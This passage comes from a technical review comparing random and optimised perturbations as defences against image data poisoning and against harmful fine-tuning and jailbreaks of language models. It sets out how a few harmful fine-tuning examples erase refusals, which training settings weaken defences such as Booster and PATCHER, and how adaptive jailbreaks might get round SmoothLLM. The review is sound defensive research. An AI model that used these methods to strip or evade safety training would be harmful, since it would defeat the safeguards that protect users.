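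Dang and colleagues explain the transfer failures by the structure of the shortcuts. Error-minimising noise is easy to separate with a linear classifier, NTGA's noise less so, and autoregressive noise not at all. The search transferred worse as the noise became harder to separate. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) found that existing unlearnable examples consistently make trained networks behave more linearly, which gives some support for the importance of linear shortcuts. But Dang and colleagues' explanation rests on very few cases, and they don't know how separable the SEP and DeepConfuse noise is. Autoregressive noise was also the hardest for random sampling, so a mismatch with the search can't explain all of the difficulty.

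The search for transformations and adversarial training are both meant to raise a model's loss, but only adversarial training worked consistently across protections. This may be because the search stops before the final model starts training. The transformations target the shortcut that the surrogate learned, and the search can't adjust them if the final model learns a different one. Repeating the search during training would test this explanation.

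The hand-picked transformations beat both alternatives in every row except DeepConfuse, where random sampling was slightly better. However, their accuracy on unprotected images was lower, at 91.93%, compared with 95.57% for the search and 94.78% for random sampling. Hand-picking also involved some tuning, since a poor combination of the same transformations reached only 69.24% on error-minimising noise. Dang and colleagues suspect that their search fell short because it has to approximate gradients through transformations that have none, and the approximation errors build up.

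### New protections and pretrained networks

Data owners can also optimise their perturbations against the defences. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) proposes perturbations that don't depend on a particular band of spatial frequencies, which makes them harder to filter out. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations kept accuracy low, often close to chance, against augmentation, adversarial training and three specialised defences. Adversarial training therefore won't necessarily work against new protections just because it worked against earlier ones.

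A scraper with a pretrained network may not need noise at all. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, retrained every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. It reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean images. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze the first two of the network's four blocks and reached 79.3% accuracy on autoregressive data, up from 13.9% when they trained from scratch.

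Frozen layers helped the attacker with targeted poisons, but most unlearnable examples rely on the network learning the shortcut from the start. Wang and colleagues argue that pretrained early layers respond mainly to natural image content and filter out much of the added noise. When they optimised perturbations for one set of pretrained weights, the protection transferred poorly to other weights.

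Li and colleagues had more success with a different objective. They optimised a pattern for each class so that adding it to an image from another class made a pretrained network predict the pattern's class, overriding the features it had already learned. Four pretrained networks with different architectures then reached only 14% to 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

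## Can strong random noise remove poisons if the data is then denoised?

Adding strong random noise and then denoising removes most of the poisons that researchers have tested. Strong Gaussian noise hides small changes to an image, and a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, then restores a usable picture. This has stopped nearly all targeted poisons of ordinary strength, but some unlearnable examples survive it. Some versions have mathematical guarantees, but these cover only changes far smaller than those attackers make.

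### How much noise hides a poison

Suppose that a defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image x and to its poisoned version x + δ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two noisy versions apart. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probability densities. For a noisy clean image x + ξ, this is the average of (‖ξ − δ‖₂² − ‖ξ‖₂²)/(2σ²). The term containing ξ·δ averages to zero, which leaves

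KL = ‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²)

Only the size of the poison matters, not its shape. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, ‖δ‖₂² is about 3.02. The last column below shows how often the best possible detector would guess wrong, even if it knew both x and δ:

| σ (pixels from 0 to 1) | KL divergence | Error of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 nats | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 6 nats | 4% |
| 1 | 1.5 nats | 19% |

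A change of 16/255 has four times the divergence. Denoising can't increase the divergence if the poisons didn't influence the denoiser, because no processing of the noisy image can recover information the noise destroyed.

However, the divergences of separate images add up. At σ = 1, 500 full-strength poisons of 8/255 have a combined divergence of about 756 nats. A training set can therefore still carry a clear signal if all its poisons push the model the same way, even when each one is hard to detect.

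Noise this strong also hides the image. *NADD* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning inputs at prediction time, describes how more noise removes more of an attack but makes the denoiser more likely to produce an image of the wrong class.

### ECLIPSE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, used this approach against unlearnable examples. They proved that as noise builds up over time t, the poisoned and clean data distributions never move further apart:

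∂KL/∂t = −½ g(t)² × F ≤ 0

Here g(t) sets how fast the noise grows, and F is the Fisher divergence, another measure of difference that is never negative. The theorem applies to any poison, but it doesn't give the amount of noise needed.

The defence has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of clean images from the same distribution as the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used 4% of the training set's size, or 2,000 images.
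2. Add four more copies of this set and train a diffusion model on the result.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every protected training image, and use the diffusion model to remove it.
4. Turn each image grey with probability 0.4, then add light Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

A ResNet-18 averaged 27.2% accuracy across nine kinds of protected CIFAR-10 data without a defence and 83.7% with ECLIPSE. JPEG compression reached 79.5% and adversarial training 75.6%. On unprotected data, ECLIPSE lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 90.4%, while JPEG lowered it to 85.2%. On ImageNet images, ECLIPSE barely outperformed JPEG, averaging 62.1% compared with 61.9%.

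### What survives the denoiser

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy after training on five kinds of protected data:

| Treatment | Error-minimising | Linearly separable | SEP | Autoregressive | Fowl and colleagues' poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 26.2% |
| Light noise only | 20.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% | 33.1% | 84.9% |
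| Diffusion only | 27.5% | 39.9% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| Diffusion and light noise | 61.3% | 68.7% | 84.1% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| All steps | 82.8% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.3% | 86.1% |

Diffusion alone worked well on the last two kinds but poorly on the first two, which consist of broad colour patterns. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain that noise absorbs broad patterns more slowly. By the KL formula, though, the noise hides broad and fine patterns of the same size equally well, so the difference probably comes from the denoiser. The best linear denoiser keeps a fraction

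S / (S + σ²)

of each spatial frequency, where S is the variance of natural images at that frequency. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the denoiser keeps most of a broad colour pattern along with the picture. Greyscale conversion removes much of what remains.

The best noise level depended on the poison. When the noising stage of the full method went from 50 steps to 150, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 84.0% on SEP data but fell from 88.3% to 84.4% on autoregressive data.

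The second row of the table also shows that random noise can work against some unlearnable examples without optimisation or a denoiser. Light Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy from 26.2% to 84.9% on Fowl and colleagues' poisons, and from 16.8% to 89.5% on poisons that gave each class one random pattern. Fowl and colleagues had found random noise useless against their own poisons, but they limited it to 8 brightness steps, and their undefended model scored only 7.25%. Stronger noise and weaker poisons may both explain the different result.

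The reported comparison with AVATAR, an earlier diffusion defence, is less informative. AVATAR's CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-18 are identical to those for ECLIPSE's diffusion step alone, on all eight attacks in both tables. ECLIPSE's lead over AVATAR therefore seems to measure only the value of the correction step.

### Guarantees from noisy training sets

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extended randomised smoothing to backdoors by voting over models instead of noisy inputs. Each model trains on a copy of the training set with new Gaussian noise on every image. If r training images contain the same trigger δ, its presence in those images can't change the vote as long as

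‖δ‖₂ < σ/(2√r) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The √r appears because the evidence from separate images adds up.

On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 networks on 0.1% of the training data, with noise of σ = 0.2. The trigger had an ℓ2 size of 0.1, enough to change one value by about 25 brightness steps or every value by about half a step. They certified correct answers for about 24% of the triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model. Clean accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 200 networks and certified correct answers for between 9% and 16% of such images.

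Under Weber and colleagues' formula, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models at σ = 0.2 can certify against a trigger only up to a size of about 0.49/√r, where r is the number of poisoned images. A trigger of size 0.1 is covered only if it appears in no more than about 24 images. With 500 poisoned images, the limit falls to 0.022, which is equivalent to changing one pixel value by less than 6 brightness steps. The guarantee applies only to the trigger pattern, and they point out that wrong labels in the training data can still do harm.

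Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, added a denoiser. Each of their models trains on a newly noised and denoised copy of the data. Denoising happens after the noise, so the Gaussian argument still holds, and the models are more accurate because they train on more natural images. The vote can't change if the combined ℓ2 size of the changes to all training images is below

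σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the winning label's share. They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, or 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most.

This guarantee also covers only small changes. At σ = 1, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models would certify a radius of about 3.2. But 500 poisons that use the full budget of 16/255 have a combined ℓ2 size of √500 × 3.48, or about 78. Spread across those 500 images, a radius of 3.2 covers changes of only about two-thirds of a brightness step per value. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin describe their guarantee as covering 2 brightness steps, but they convert brightness steps to ℓ2 size for only one image.

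To recover some accuracy, they also tried training for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned data before switching to the denoised data. The guarantee then fails because the final model depends on poisons that no noise has hidden, although they state that the guarantee still holds. Their other approach, starting from a network pretrained on separate clean data, avoids this problem.

Borgnia and colleagues take a different route to a guarantee. Their DP-InstaHide averages k training images and adds Laplace noise of scale b. Each image contributes only 1/k of the average, so less noise is needed to hide it. If the method produces T mixed images, the privacy parameter satisfies

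κ ≤ T/(kb)

As with DP-SGD, l poisons then can't reduce the attacker's expected cost below e^(−lκ) times its original value. The proof assumes that any two images differ by at most 1 in the ℓ1 norm, but CIFAR-10 images with pixels from 0 to 1 can differ by up to 3,072. For k = 4, noise of 16 brightness steps and 50,000 mixed images, κ is about 600 million after the noise is rescaled to match this assumption. Even without rescaling, the paper's tighter formula gives a κ of about 210. In both cases, the guaranteed minimum cost is practically zero, even for one poison.

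Borgnia and colleagues find that the theory still predicts fairly well which combinations of mixing and noise stop gradient matching. The privacy parameter may therefore help a defender choose settings, although it guarantees almost nothing at these noise levels.

### Denoising compared with friendly noise

Bhat and colleagues compared two denoisers directly with friendly noise. Their method, PureGen, cleans the dataset once, and the classifier then trains in the ordinary way. One version uses their energy-based model to move each image towards lower energy E. It repeats the step

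x ← x − τ ∇ₓE(x) + √(2τ) × new Gaussian noise

usually 150 times, where τ is the step size. The other version adds and removes noise with a diffusion model, usually over 75 steps. They trained this model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, so that it would learn to restore images instead of creating them from pure noise.

The table gives poison success, with clean accuracy in brackets. "Friendly noise" includes its random component. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

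| Attack and dataset | No defence | Friendly noise | JPEG | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 44% (94.8%) | 0% (91.2%) | 0% (90.0%) | 0% (90.9%) | 1% (93.0%) |
| Gradient matching, Tiny-ImageNet | 26% (65.2%) | 2% (42.7%) | 10% (60.0%) | 0% (50.5%) | 2% (63.3%) |
| Narcissus, CINIC-10 | 62.1% (86.3%) | 11.2% (77.5%) | 18.9% (81.1%) | 4.8% (79.4%) | 7.7% (82.4%) |
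| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-100 | 98% (70.1%) | 19% (60.9%) | 8% (50.4%) | 9% (54.5%) | 6% (65.0%) |

The energy-based version kept accuracy higher than friendly noise in all four tests, by almost 21 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The diffusion version did not do so consistently. For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, there was also a large difference in the worst case that the averages don't show. For the worst class, the trigger succeeded on 83.0% of images with friendly noise and 2.5% with the energy-based version.

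Cleaning CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 with the diffusion model. Ordinary training then took 3,690 seconds. Training with friendly noise took 11,502 seconds in total, and a defender has to repeat this for each new classifier. These figures exclude the time needed to train the denoisers.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found a smaller advantage for denoising. They tested each defence on 100 attacks, with σ = 0.1 for their own method:

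| Attack | Friendly noise | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 10% (90.2%) | 0% (93.5%) |
| Gradient matching | 8% (87.6%) | 9% (86.5%) |
| Sleeper Agent | 14% (87.4%) | 17% (86.0%) |

Denoising was clearly better than friendly noise only against Bullseye Polytope, where the victim starts from a pretrained network. Against the two attacks on models trained from scratch, friendly noise did slightly better on both measures, although the differences in poison success could be due to chance. The results don't support the paper's claim that its defence is by far the most effective.

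Increasing the noise to σ = 0.25 reduced gradient matching's success rate to 3%, but accuracy fell to 71.9%. At σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 46.0% and the success rate rose to 9%. Many of these successes were probably ordinary errors, since a model that is wrong 54% of the time would choose any particular wrong label about 6% of the time.

Larger images also need more noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in every trial after denoising at σ = 0.1. These images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so a full-strength poison has four times the KL divergence at the same σ.

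### Do defenders need the noise?

Gaussian noise may not be necessary if the denoiser discards the poison. *PUREVQ-GAN* adds no noise and rebuilds each image from learned codes. Its encoder turns an image into an 8 × 8 grid, and each position takes the nearest of 512 codes. Poison success was close to zero even with 64 codes, so a larger set mainly improved image quality. Purification takes a single pass through the network, and the paper reports that it is more than 50 times as fast as repeated denoising.

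Research on prediction-time defences suggests the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that denoisers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes into a more consistent pattern. A defence against poisons could work similarly, by disrupting the precise changes that an attack needs without recovering the clean image.

### Clean data and stronger poisons

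A defender who can't trust the training data may also lack clean data for training the denoiser. ECLIPSE needs only 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, and more didn't consistently help. Doubling the clean set lowered average accuracy from 83.8% to 80.8%, mainly because accuracy on SEP data fell from 82.9% to 65.5%. A better-trained diffusion model may restore more fine detail, including the poison.

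Bhat and colleagues trained their denoisers on other public images, and also tested what happens if those images are poisoned. They poisoned every class with Narcissus at 16 brightness steps and used the same attack against the classifier. With the diffusion denoiser, attack success was 2.9%, compared with 4.6% when the denoiser's training data was clean. The energy-based denoiser was less reliable, with attack success rising from 8.7% to 17.7%. Clean data may therefore matter less for diffusion models in practice, but the mathematical guarantees still require that the attacker has not influenced the denoiser.

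The type of image used to train the denoisers matters too. When Bhat and colleagues trained them on flowers or faces, both denoisers still stopped most poisons in CIFAR-10, but classifiers lost more accuracy with the diffusion denoiser than with the other one.

Stronger poisons can still work after either version. When Narcissus altered 10% of CIFAR-10, equivalent to an entire class, by up to 16 steps, it succeeded on 99.4% of triggered images without a defence, 69.4% after diffusion and 77.5% after the energy-based method. Alternating between the two methods several times reduced the success rate to 53.8%.

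If the attacker has also changed an image's label, the defender needs to correct the label as well as clean the image. In *DataElixir*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) look for images whose predicted label changes during diffusion, then use a separately trained model to find the correct label. They report that this works against nine backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy.

### Are current attacks weak?

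Hong, Carlini and Kurakin conclude that current poisoning attacks are weak, because poisons of 16 brightness steps fail against a defence that guarantees protection only against much smaller changes. They acknowledge that the guarantee may instead understate the defence's protection. Correcting their conversion for 500 poisons widens the gap between the guarantee and the experiments, but doesn't show which explanation is right.

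A third possibility is that the attacks weren't designed for this defence. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used existing attacks, which don't account for the denoiser when crafting poisons. Attackers could instead average their gradients over many noise draws and backpropagate them through the denoiser.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on ECLIPSE, and the model still reached 82.6% accuracy. But they optimised the perturbations against a classifier built from the diffusion model's network and the correction step, without simulating the full process of adding and removing noise. They also found ECLIPSE less effective against perturbations made by filtering the image, with no size limit. The KL argument gives little assurance of protection there, because the noise needed grows with the size of the change.

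Data owners have started to design protections that survive denoising. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) protects pictures from people who want to adapt an image generator to them. It changes a diffusion model's internal representation of the image instead of changing the pixels directly. The paper reports that the protection resisted removal in tests with 10 to 250 steps of diffusion cleaning.

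## How do random and optimised perturbations compare in protecting language models?

Optimised perturbations seem to protect language models while losing less accuracy than random ones, but few experiments compare the two fairly. Random noise in a model's weights can suppress harmful behaviour learned from a customer's data, but strong noise also destroys the skill the customer wanted. An optimised perturbation can target the harmful behaviour more precisely. Most of these defences weaken when the customer's data contains more harmful examples or the training is more intense.

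### Harmful fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. Some companies then let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a few of those examples answer harmful requests, the model may stop refusing such requests in general. Ten harmful question-and-answer pairs can be enough, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

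This is a form of poisoning, but the examples don't need hidden changes because they openly demonstrate the unwanted behaviour. The provider's difficulty is finding them among ordinary data.

Researchers usually report a harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the share of harmful test requests for which a separate moderation model classes the model's answer as unsafe. Task accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's task. The harmful score should be read alongside task accuracy, because a broken model rarely produces a usable harmful answer. In one test, for example, a model protected by a defence called SaLoRA had a harmful score of 1.1%, but its accuracy on school maths problems was only 3.9%.

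Harmful scores also depend heavily on the set-up. After fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples, a model with ordinary safety training scored 48.6% in one of the papers below and 1.3% in another, even though the two papers share several authors. Therefore, only comparisons within the same paper are reliable.

### Noise added to the weights after fine-tuning

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of noise on models already trained on harmful data. They first added Gaussian noise to the weights at intensities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. As the noise grew, both the harmful score and task accuracy fell. At 0.1, accuracy was 0.7%, compared with about 16% for a fine-tuned model without noise in their main tests.

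They then optimised the perturbation. Let g be the loss on the customer's data and h the loss on harmful answers that the provider has collected, so that a high h means the model is unlikely to give such answers. Panacea chooses the weights w and the perturbation ε to

maximise λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w), with ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ

The first term rewards a perturbation that makes harmful answers less likely, and the second rewards learning the customer's task. Each training step has three parts:

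1. Compute the gradient of g on a batch of customer data and the gradient of h on a batch of harmful data.
2. Set ε = ρ × ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖₂, the change of length ρ that raises the harmful loss fastest, to a first approximation.
3. Compute the harmful gradient again at w + ε, then update the weights by w ← w + η[λ(∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w)], where η is the learning rate.

After the last step, the provider adds the latest ε to the weights.

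Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original ones fixed. The table compares each model before and after adding the final perturbation:

| Model and task | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, school maths | 44.3% → 20.1% | 16.0% → 16.7% |
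| Llama 2 7B, sentiment of film reviews | 56.1% → 32.2% | 94.3% → 92.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, news topics | 54.8% → 44.5% | 83.8% → 81.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 23.0% → 18.7% | 44.2% → 48.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, school maths | 39.6% → 10.7% | 52.0% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, school maths | 14.1% → 5.2% | 65.7% → 65.4% |

The optimised perturbation lowered the harmful score in every test, with at most a small loss of accuracy, but making it too large reduces accuracy further. On the maths task, a perturbation 1.5 times the default size worked better than the default, cutting the harmful score to 12.9% with accuracy unchanged at 16.8%. Doubling the default size cut the harmful score to 8.3% but lowered accuracy to 15.1%. At five times the default size, the harmful score was 2.1% and accuracy only 6.3%.

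### Why the direction matters

As with noise on images, a random perturbation usually has only a small component in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The adapter has about 25 million weights, so that component is typically 1/5,000 of the perturbation's length. Random noise therefore has to be far larger than an optimised perturbation to have the same effect, and noise that large disturbs the model in other ways.

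The perturbation sizes in *Panacea* are consistent with this. The optimised perturbation had a length of at most 5. If the noise intensities are standard deviations and the noise was added to the same adapter weights, the random noise ranged in length from about 5 to about 500. Wang and colleagues plot the harmful scores for random noise but don't list them, and they don't compare the two kinds at equal length or equal accuracy. The experiment therefore supports optimising the direction, but it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

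The objective also doesn't explicitly protect accuracy on the customer's task, because it measures the task loss g at w, before the perturbation is added. The perturbed model probably stays accurate because the perturbation is small and the gradients for harmful answers and for the customer's task point in largely different directions.

Reducing λ to a tenth of its default raised the harmful score only from 20.1% to 22.5%, so much of the benefit may come from the single gradient step against harmful answers at the end of ordinary fine-tuning, rather than from the training term. The choice of objective still matters. When Wang and colleagues simply maximised λh(w) − g(w) during fine-tuning, the lowest harmful score without a collapse was 39.1%.

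### Noise in the embeddings during safety training

A provider can also prepare the model before any customer data arrives. This requires extra computation only once, whereas Panacea lengthens each customer's fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.42 hours.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for a piece of text. Their defence trains the model to keep refusing when its embeddings shift. It resembles adversarial training, with the perturbation inside the network:

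minimise over w the [ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and ε contains a change to the embeddings in every layer. A first pass through the model computes the gradient of L with respect to the embeddings and scales it to length ρ to give ε. A second pass trains the weights with ε added to the embeddings. Because of the extra pass, safety training takes about twice as long.

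Huang and colleagues compared this perturbation with Gaussian noise on Llama 2 7B, using the film-review task:

| Perturbation in safety training | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 0.001 | 56.4% | 93.8% |
| Gaussian, variance 0.005 | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Gaussian, variance 0.1 | 37.2% | 56.4% |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 16.6% | 46.6% |
| Optimised, ρ = 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
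| Optimised, ρ = 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| Optimised, ρ = 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

The task has two answers, so an accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing. Random noise lowered the harmful score substantially only when it left the model unable to do the task. The fairest comparison is between the first and fifth rows, which have almost equal accuracy. Optimising the perturbation lowered the harmful score by 7.4 points in that comparison, a little over twice the standard error from testing 500 requests.

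This is the most direct evidence that optimisation helps, but it has two weaknesses. Accuracy fell by 20 points between variances of 0.001 and 0.005, and a value in between might have given a better balance. Huang and colleagues also say only that the random noise was added "to the model" at each step, so it may not have gone into the embeddings. If it did not, the comparison changes the location of the noise as well as its direction.

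Another defence, RepNoise, trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful text resemble random Gaussian noise, which should make harmful knowledge harder to recover. RepNoise lowered the harmful score from 45.8% to 32.0% in the *Panacea* tests, but only from 33.7% to 32.1% in the tests of Booster, a defence that perturbs the weights.

### Simulated attacks on the weights

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training. With f as the loss on safe answers and h again as the loss on harmful ones, they

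minimise f(w) + λ[ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖₂) ]

The bracketed term measures how much one harmful training step of length α would lower the harmful loss. Keeping this reduction small should make the model slow to learn harmful answers.

For a small step, the bracketed term in Booster's objective is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖₂, so Booster steers training towards weights where the harmful gradient is small. Panacea maximises its first term, which is approximately λρ‖∇h(w)‖₂, and so steers training towards weights where that gradient is large. Booster therefore makes harmful behaviour harder to learn, while Panacea makes it easier to remove with a final step.

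On the film-review task with 10% harmful data, Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3% and left accuracy at about 93%. Vaccine lowered the score to 28.3% in the same test. But Booster needs careful tuning. With a simulated step of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the harmful score was 72.4%, far worse than with no defence. Booster also needed enough harmful examples to simulate the attack. The harmful score was 5.1% with 50 examples but 54.0% with 20.

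Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster in a method called VaccineBooster. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the combination had the lowest score from a commercial moderation system, 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. However, it refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Booster alone refused 50%.

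These percentages come from ten requests, so the difference is between two refusals and five, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A second run of the same combination produced four refusals. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the lack of an undefended baseline. They also set Booster's λ to 0.001. Its developers used 5 and found much weaker protection even at 0.1, so Booster may have contributed almost nothing in this experiment.

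Huang and colleagues had already tested a combination of Vaccine and Booster on a larger scale. Averaged over five customer dataset sizes, the harmful score was 41.2% for the combination, 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone. The combination's accuracy was within one percentage point of each method's. Adding the embedding perturbation to Booster therefore seems to help slightly.

### Stronger and longer fine-tuning

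All three defences let through more harmful behaviour as the attack grows. In the table, the arrows show how the harmful score changes with the customer's data:

| Defence | Change in the data | Ordinary safety training | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1% → 20% harmful | 49.8% → 60.0% | 42.2% → 56.6% |
| Booster | 500 → 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 13.6% → 75.3% | 3.8% → 50.9% |
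| Panacea | 5% → 20% harmful | 27.5% → 67.0% | 9.9% → 34.8% |

Panacea kept the largest share of its benefit, though its harmful score reached 65.5% when half of the data was harmful.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter even more. On the maths task with 10% harmful data, Booster lowered the harmful score from 23.2% to 9.5% in its developers' tests. In the *Panacea* tests, which doubled the fine-tuning learning rate, Booster lowered it only from 45.8% to 42.3%. Other settings also differed, but the result makes sense because Booster prepares the model for only one harmful step, while the customer's training takes about 2,000.

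*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* examines a stronger attacker who has the model's weights and retrains all of them. Panacea can't help here, because the attacker can simply leave out the final perturbation. The paper's defence, PATCHER, simulates a longer attack. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

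½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers. The model thus learns to refuse both with and without the harmful change. PATCHER repeats this cycle 15 times. Reusing δ saves computation, but the whole procedure still takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The researchers then attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 200 harmful examples among 800 maths problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fully answered, on three sets of test requests:

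| Safety training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Vaccine and Booster did no better than ordinary safety training and often did worse. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps, and simulating more steps helped up to about 300.

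PATCHER's lead is less certain than the table suggests, because a single language model, Qwen3-Max, judged the answers. With this judge, PATCHER beat ordinary safety training by an average of 30 points over the three sets. With four other judges, the lead was only 3 to 6 points. The paper treats these checks as support for its conclusion, and PATCHER did come first each time, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the judge. Vaccine and Booster did worse than ordinary safety training with all five judges.

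*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also reports attacks that weaken PATCHER. PATCHER kept its lead when attackers trained for more steps on the same data, but larger datasets reduced its protection. With LoRA and a learning rate five times the default, attack success rose above 60%. Switching the optimiser to RMSProp raised the average to 44.9%. An attacker can try several such settings and use whichever works best.

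The main experiments on Booster and PATCHER don't include random weight changes of the same length as the simulated attacks. Without them, we can't tell how much these defences benefit from the direction of the change and how much from training the model to tolerate any change. None of the experiments in this comparison used a model with more than 13 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

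### Attacks written into the prompt

An attacker who can't retrain a model can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer a harmful request. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters that an optimiser found. These strings are the closest equivalent in text to adversarial images.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in such strings cut attack success to below 1% when the changes inserted extra characters or altered a continuous stretch, but not when they replaced scattered characters with random ones. The strings are more fragile than the image poisons that survived random noise, perhaps because changing one character can replace a whole word or word fragment in the model's input.

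The SmoothLLM defence makes several randomly altered copies of the whole prompt, collects the model's answer to each, and lets the majority decide whether to refuse. This applies the voting idea of randomised smoothing to text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes it as a wrapper for any language model, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model.

Voting helps only if the attack fails on most copies. If an attack works on each copy independently with probability 20%, it succeeds on a majority of ten copies only 0.6% of the time. If the probability is 60%, it succeeds on a majority 63% of the time, so voting gives no protection. An adaptive attacker would therefore look for a prompt that survives most random changes, just as an attacker on images averages over noise. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, reports that SmoothLLM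 showed some resistance to two adaptive attacks, but its own developers designed both, and independent attackers might do better.

Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences are harder to disrupt, because a language model, like a human reader, can usually understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. Filters that reject improbable text are a simpler defence with the same limitation. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that they readily catch meaningless strings but are less effective against other attacks.

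*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes to prompts with rewrites that keep the meaning, and trains a policy network to choose among them. In tests with three models and three attacks, it reports the best balance of protection and performance on ordinary prompts among the defences compared. Because the method changes both the kind of alteration and the way of choosing it, the result doesn't show how much optimising the choice helps.

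Robust Prompt Optimization, which Zhou, Li and Wang proposed in 2024, optimises a short string that the defender adds to the prompt. It searches for the string that makes a safe answer most likely even against the most effective attack prompts, so it resembles adversarial training with the model's weights fixed. With the finished string in place, the model generates only one answer per request, while SmoothLLM needs one for every perturbed copy of the prompt. However, because the string is fixed, an attacker who obtains it can optimise a new jailbreak against it.

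Training against weight changes may protect against jailbreaks too. In the PATCHER experiments, an attack that optimises meaningless strings succeeded on 53.5% of requests after ordinary safety training, 44.0% after Booster and 15.0% after PATCHER. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests in ordinary language still succeeded on 53.5% after PATCHER, compared with 95.5% after ordinary safety training. Vaccine made the model more vulnerable to both attacks, with success rates of 85.0% and 99.5%.

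## When does optimising noise improve accuracy on ordinary data?

Optimised noise can raise accuracy on ordinary data, usually by less than three points, and well-tuned random noise often gives much of the same gain. Results also depend on what counts as ordinary data. Researchers test on clean images like those in the training set, on images altered by blur, weather or sensor noise, and on new tasks with only a few training examples. A method that improves accuracy on one of these tests can reduce it on another.

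### New tasks with few examples

In few-shot learning, a network has to learn new classes from as little as one image each. A common method, MAML, practises on many small tasks to find starting weights θ that adapt well. For each task, it takes gradient steps of size α on the training examples:

θ* = θ − α ∇_θ L_train(θ)

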